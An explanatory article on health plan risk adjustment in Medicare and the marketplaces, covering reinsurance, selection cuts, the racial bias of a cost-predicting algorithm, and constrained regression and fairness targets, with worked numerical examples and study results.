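The US marketplaces have had a permanent form of reinsurance, called the high-cost risk pool, since 2018. It initially repaid insurers 60 percent of a member's costs above $1 million. Because the threshold is so high, the pool protects small insurers against a catastrophic bill but does almost nothing about ordinary heavy users of care.

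Lower reinsurance thresholds would affect selection more, but would also further weaken plans' incentive to control spending. Layton and McGuire (2016), in *Marketplace Plan Payment Options for Dealing with High-Cost Enrollees*, found that payments match individual costs and protect small insurers better if the regulator re-estimates the payment formula to account for the reinsurance. Otherwise plans are paid twice for the same bills, once through the reinsurance and once through the amount for the diagnosis.

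Fiedler suggests a form of reinsurance for Medicare in which one part of the risk score would be a percentage of a member's spending above a threshold. The other part would resemble the present score, but CMS would estimate it from the spending that the first part did not cover. This would also weaken plans' incentive to record diagnoses. If people with a certain diagnosis cost $5,000 more than others, and reinsurance covers $2,000 of that, a plan gains only $3,000 by recording the diagnosis.

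Plans and hospitals might respond by shifting prices. A plan could agree to pay a hospital $10,000 more for a patient whose costs are already above the threshold, in exchange for $7,000 off other patients' bills. With 60 percent reinsurance, the plan pays $4,000 of the increase and saves $7,000, so it gains $3,000. The hospital also gains $3,000, and reinsurance covers the remaining $6,000 of the increase. Such deals would be easiest where one company owns both the plan and the provider. Fiedler proposes calculating every repayment at traditional Medicare's prices, whatever the plan paid.

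### Cutting payments by the amount of selection

A regulator could also leave the formula alone and reduce payments by the amount that selection adds. Fiedler proposes that CMS publish a method for measuring favorable selection each year and reduce all risk scores accordingly, as it does for coding. If CMS had no method of its own, it could use MedPAC's. Publishing the method in advance would make it harder for CMS to choose a smaller cut under pressure.

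The potential saving is the $57 billion that MedPAC attributes to selection in 2026. Removing that much selection would require cutting risk scores by about 9 percent, or about 5 percent if Humana's lower estimates are right. Plans would probably absorb part of the cut by bidding lower, as MedPAC found they did while CMS phased in V28. Their rebates still reached a record in 2026.

This kind of cut does not change which members a plan prefers among people with the same score. Taking 9 percent from a payment of $12,000 lowers the profit on a light user from $6,000 to $4,920 and raises the loss on a heavy user from $24,000 to $25,080, so the difference between them is still $30,000.

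When members have different risk scores, a percentage cut in payments can even make healthier members more profitable than sicker ones. Suppose a plan receives $30,000 for a member who costs $27,000, and $6,000 for one who costs $4,500. It earns $3,000 on the sicker member and $1,500 on the healthier one. After a 9 percent cut in payments, it earns $300 on the sicker member and $960 on the healthier one. The larger dollar cut for the sicker member would be justified if plans had been overpaid by the same percentage at every level of risk. MedPAC has found favorable selection among people with both low and high scores, but it is a further assumption that the percentage is the same for both.

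The cut would also fall on plans that have no favorable selection. A plan with 80 light users in every 100 members, which broke even before the cut, would lose $1,080 per member, while a plan with 90 would still earn $1,920. The first plan would have to cut its benefits or find more light users, so the pressure to select could increase. Fiedler acknowledges that adjustments tailored to each plan would be better, but says they are difficult to make. He argues that doing nothing would not put plans on an equal footing either, and would leave payments less accurate on average.

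## When past spending understates need

People who have trouble getting care can cost a plan little even when they are very ill. A formula can therefore predict their spending accurately and still set the plan's payment too low to treat them properly. Better data, reinsurance and cuts to risk scores may not correct this shortfall, because they are meant to bring payments closer to what members cost.

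### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-known demonstration comes from outside plan payment. Many health systems give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Places in these programs are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product that predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's claims, without using race.

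The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients with scores in the top 3 percent qualified for the program automatically, and doctors considered admitting others who scored above the 55th percentile.

The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The algorithm did well by the calibration test that CMS applies to its own formula. But at the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

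The gap arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than care for white patients with the same specific conditions. All of them had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transportation and work, patients' distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

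The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A real algorithm would probably achieve less, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the same data, each to predict something different.

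| What the algorithm predicted | Black share of the top 3 percent | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the prediction target nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made the model somewhat worse at finding the most expensive people. Doctors' judgment had raised the share much less. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores.

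The company that made the algorithm repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the company and the researchers changed the target to an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. They then began work on a version for wider use. Even the new target may understate illness among people who rarely see a doctor, since a condition counts only after someone diagnoses it.

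### How low spending leads to low payment

Using cost as the target is better justified for plan payment, because a plan has to pay its members' bills. It becomes a problem when those bills are low because members are not getting care they need.

Suppose 100 people have the same illness, and adequate care costs $10,000 a year per person. Eighty receive it. The other 20 have few specialists nearby and get only some of the care they need, which costs $7,000 a year per person.

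| How Medicare pays | Payment for each underserved member | Plan's profit if care stays at $7,000 | Plan's profit if it provides adequate care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same average for all 100 | $9,400 | +$2,400 | −$600 |
| Each group's past spending | $7,000 | $0 | −$3,000 |
| Cost of adequate care | $10,000 | +$3,000 | $0 |

Paying plans according to each group's past spending is the most accurate method, but it also makes adequate care hardest for them to afford. A plan breaks even if it keeps spending low but loses $3,000 on each of the 20 if it treats them properly.

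*Data transformations to improve the performance of health plan payment methods* (Bergquist, Layton and colleagues, 2019) describes a feedback loop in which payments affect the care that plans provide, and spending on that care determines later payments. In its deliberately extreme example, plans ration cancer care so severely that patients cost only $1,000 each. If a regulator then pays $1,000 for each cancer patient, plans have no reason to stop rationing. The loop is weaker in Medicare because CMS fits the payment formula on data from traditional Medicare, though plans still influence who remains in that program. Fitting the formula on plans' own records, as CMS is considering, would link the care they provide directly to their later payments.

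The current Medicare formula works more like the first row of the table, because it leaves out race and most social circumstances. McWilliams, Weinreb and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Adjustment And Promoting Health Equity In Population-Based Payment*, found that the formula overpredicts yearly spending for Black and Hispanic beneficiaries living in the community by $376 to $1,264. These beneficiaries have worse health and physical functioning than white beneficiaries, but Medicare spends less on them after risk adjustment.

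When groups with poor access to care spend less than they need, the usual measure counts them as overpaid, and the standard remedy would be to add a variable and pay less for them. McWilliams and colleagues warn that adding social factors as predictors may therefore achieve little or do harm. According to AJMC's *Adding Social Factors to Risk Adjustment Not Enough to Reach Health Equity*, they concluded that paying more than current spending for groups with poor access, and less than current spending for others, would encourage plans to attract those groups. More powerful prediction does not solve this problem, because models such as the machine-learning one Shenfeld and colleagues built are also trained on past Medicare costs.

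### Choosing payments for the incentives they create

In *Optimal Risk Adjustment in Markets with Adverse Selection* (2000), the economists Jacob Glazer and Thomas McGuire proposed setting payments based on how they affect plans rather than how accurately they predict costs. They treat risk adjustment as a set of taxes and subsidies. A regulator cannot easily tax a plan for having a poor specialist network, because quality is hard to specify and verify, but it can pay plans more for members who need specialists.

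The two approaches give different answers when the formula identifies sick people only imperfectly. In the earlier example of 100 members, a new variable flagged 10 of the 20 heavy users. Ordinary fitting pays $36,000 for each of them and $9,333 for everyone else, so a plan still gains $3,333 on each light user and loses $13,333 on the average heavy user. To remove both incentives, the regulator needs a payment for unflagged people, u, and one for flagged people, f, that satisfy

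u = $6,000 (the cost of a light user)

½f + ½u = $36,000 (the cost of a heavy user, half of whom have the flag)

The solution is a payment of $6,000 for each member without the flag and $66,000 for each member with it. The total is still $1.2 million, but each payment is 2.25 times as far from the $12,000 average as under ordinary fitting. Glazer and McGuire identified a simple linear adjustment of this kind. A plan now breaks even on light users and, on average, on heavy users, so it has no reason to make its specialist clinic hard to reach. However, the payments fit individual costs worse than a flat $12,000 would. Their R-squared is −0.25, compared with 0.44 for ordinary fitting.

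The same calculation can account for unmet need. If adequate care for a heavy user would cost $40,000, the regulator can use that figure, which raises the payment for a flagged person to $74,000.

The method assumes that anything that attracts or deters heavy users has the same effect on those with and without the flag. A plan that could single out the flagged ones would earn $30,000 on each. The reward for adding a false flag also rises from $26,667 to $60,000, which may help explain why regulators still mostly use ordinary predictions.

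Glazer, McGuire and Shi (2018) later applied the same idea to the choice between a basic and a more generous plan. In *Risk Adjustment of Health Plan Payments to Correct Inefficient Plan Choice*, they used seven years of national survey data to show how a regulator could find payments that lead to efficient choices.

Chan (2026), in *Dynamic Risk Adjustment in Markets with Persistent Risk and Manipulable Signals*, uses a theoretical model to argue that a high R-squared can reduce welfare and that recalculating payments every year can penalize plans for prevention. For example, if a condition costs $3,000 a year and the formula pays exactly $3,000 for it, a plan that spends $500 to prevent it saves $3,000 on care but loses $3,000 in payment, so it ends up $500 worse off.

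### Changing the data before fitting the formula

Bergquist and colleagues kept the ordinary regression but changed its spending data. They used 1.5 million people in traditional Medicare, with diagnoses from 2010 and spending from 2011. The formula underpaid for people with mental illness by an average of $607, so they raised the recorded spending of everyone in that group by 10 percent, a figure they call arbitrary, and refitted the formula while holding total payments constant. They compared this with adding three mental health diagnoses to the formula, and with a constrained regression that forced average payment for the group to equal its average cost.

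| | Ordinary formula | Data raised by 10% | Three diagnoses added | Constrained regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental illness and another major condition | −$1,026 | −$257 | −$789 | −$434 |
| Mental illness only | +$415 | +$748 | +$623 | +$1,058 |
| Heart disease only | −$101 | −$214 | −$170 | −$256 |
| R-squared | 11.38% | 11.32% | 11.39% | 11.35% |

The dollar figures are average payment minus average cost per person. Adding diagnoses gave the highest R-squared but did least for the people with the largest shortfall. Changing the data or imposing the constraint brought average payment close to average cost for people with mental illness as a whole, but plans would still lose money on those who also had cancer, diabetes or heart disease, and would earn even more than before on those who had mental illness alone.

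The researchers also tested the method on a group that receives too little care. People in zip codes with lower incomes, about 60 percent of the sample, received $162 less care than others after adjustment for age, sex and diagnoses. Yet the formula paid $127 more for them than they cost. Adding a variable for these zip codes removed the extra $127 by matching payment to spending.

Raising the spending data for people in poorer neighborhoods by 10 percent increased the payment for them by only $25, because the formula had no variable for neighborhood and spread the extra money across characteristics that people in richer areas also have. Raising the data and adding a neighborhood variable increased the payment by $867, from $10,055 to $10,922, but the published averages imply that total payments rose by 6 percent. If total payments had stayed at their original level, the payment would have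 been about $10,300, roughly $250 more than under the ordinary formula.

### Forbidding or penalizing underpayment of a group

Zink and Rose instead change what the regression tries to achieve. Ordinary regression minimizes Σ(Y − Ŷ)², where Y is a person's actual spending and Ŷ the prediction. A constrained regression, which Dutch researchers had already proposed, minimizes the same sum but accepts only solutions in which

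average Ŷ in the group = average Y in the group

Zink and Rose also developed a version that allows underpayment but penalizes it, by minimizing

Σ(Y − Ŷ)² + λ × (average Y in the group − average Ŷ in the group)

A larger λ puts more weight on the group's underpayment. The tests used 2015 diagnoses to predict 2016 spending for 100,000 privately insured adults. The group was the 13.8 percent of people with a mental health or substance use disorder, who cost $11,520 on average, compared with $5,880 for everyone else.

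| Method | R-squared | Underpayment per person in the group | Overpayment per person outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 12.9% | $1,872 | $293 |
| Penalty, λ = 10,000 | 12.5% | $232 | $34 |
| Constraint | 12.4% | $46 | $4 |

The constraint removed 98 percent of the underpayment and lowered R-squared by only half a percentage point. The penalty needs careful tuning, because with λ at 30,000, R-squared fell to 9 percent and the group became heavily overpaid. In simulations where the formula had the wrong form or left out relevant variables, the constraint often performed badly, while the penalty gave a better balance.

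A group's average can again hide large differences within the group. Only 2.6 percent of people had a mental health or substance use disorder covered by the formula's diagnosis categories. To balance payments for the whole group, the constraint raised the amounts for conditions included in the formula, with a 180 percent increase for schizophrenia. Plans could therefore be overpaid for some people with included conditions and still lose money on those whose disorders the formula leaves out.

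These tests treat past spending as the correct target. If people with mental illness receive too little care, matching payments to their past spending does not correct the shortfall. To account for unmet need, the regulator has to set the target above their past spending.

### Setting payments above past spending

Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, estimated what members of minority groups would cost if they had the same access to care as white beneficiaries. They fitted a regression on white beneficiaries alone, accounting for age, sex, number of diagnosed conditions, past disability and county, and applied it to everyone else. They used 2018 diagnoses to predict 2019 spending for 4.4 million people aged 65 and over in traditional Medicare who were not on Medicaid.

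| Group | Payment minus spending, ordinary formula | Extra payment to reach the target | Payment minus spending at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | −$448 | $300 | −$148 |
| Asian or Other Pacific Islander | +$1,513 | $604 | +$2,117 |
| Black | +$691 | $518 | +$1,209 |
| Hispanic | +$1,088 | $513 | +$1,601 |

They reached these targets in two ways. Constrained regression changed the amounts for conditions, and postprocessing added a fixed sum for each member of a group after the ordinary calculation. The ordinary formula explained 12.7 percent of the variation, and neither method lowered that share by more than 0.1 percentage points. The average error per person, $8,359 under the ordinary formula, rose by at most $21.

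Constrained regression can set a person's payment without using that person's race. It raises payments for conditions that are more common in the targeted groups, which also helps anyone else who has them. It generally directed more money to people in poorer counties than postprocessing did. The Netherlands already uses constrained regression to improve payment for people with several chronic illnesses.

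The targets may be too low. If minority patients are less likely to receive a diagnosis, the comparison makes them look healthier than they are.

The ordinary formula's overpayments also make favorable selection harder to estimate. MedPAC's measure doesn't distinguish people who cost less than predicted because they have poor access to care from people who need less care. Black, Hispanic and Asian beneficiaries are more likely than white beneficiaries to be in private plans, so some of what MedPAC counts as overpayment may be money that plans could spend on care these members have been missing.

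### Who benefits and who pays

The choice of groups can send money to the wrong people. In the study by Bergquist and colleagues, the shortfall in care was concentrated among people in the second and third fifths of zip codes by income. People in the poorest fifth had no shortfall, yet raising the spending data increased payments for them by $55. It increased payments for the second fifth by $21 and slightly lowered them for the third. Zink and Rose warn that regulators may favor large groups with well-funded advocates, and that a formula can protect only groups that appear in the data. Medicare's race records are partly estimates, and Medicare has no individual data on income.

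Powell, Chamberlain and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Policy Changes for Adjusting Payment to Address Health Disparities*, studied an adjustment that paid groups of doctors and hospitals in a Medicare program extra for treating disadvantaged patients. Changing how the adjustment measured neighborhoods changed who received the money.

On a fixed budget, raising payments for some people means lowering them for others. Reaching the targets in the 2025 study by postprocessing would lower payments by about $68 for each white beneficiary in the sample, for whom the formula already pays $129 less than their care costs. Reitsma and colleagues estimate that without that offset, total Medicare Advantage spending would rise by less than 2 percent. Postprocessing also makes payment depend directly on race. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that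 the law sometimes prohibits treating otherwise similar people differently in this way.

The most serious objection is that a plan may keep the extra money. In the example of the 20 underserved people, a plan paid $10,000 per person earns $3,000 on each if it leaves care unchanged. If it raises spending to $9,000, it earns only $1,000 on each and needs three times as many of these members to make the same profit. Higher payments improve care only if people notice the better care and can switch plans to get it.

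Carey found that Medicare drug plans cut copayments for diagnoses whose payments had risen, which gives some reason for optimism. But patients can compare drug copayments far more easily than access to specialists. Medicare already pays more for Black, Hispanic and Asian beneficiaries than they cost, yet gaps in access persist in private plans. Reitsma and colleagues therefore argue that regulators need other measures to ensure the money reaches patients.

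Massachusetts's Medicaid program has used social factors in setting payments since October 2016, according to *Paying for Medical and Social Complexity in Massachusetts Medicaid*. *Supporting Primary Care for Medically and Socially Complex Patients* describes a 2023 reform that increased spending on primary care through fixed payments, with higher rates for practices that offer more services. A practice must be able to provide those services to earn the higher rate, but it could still keep some of the money.
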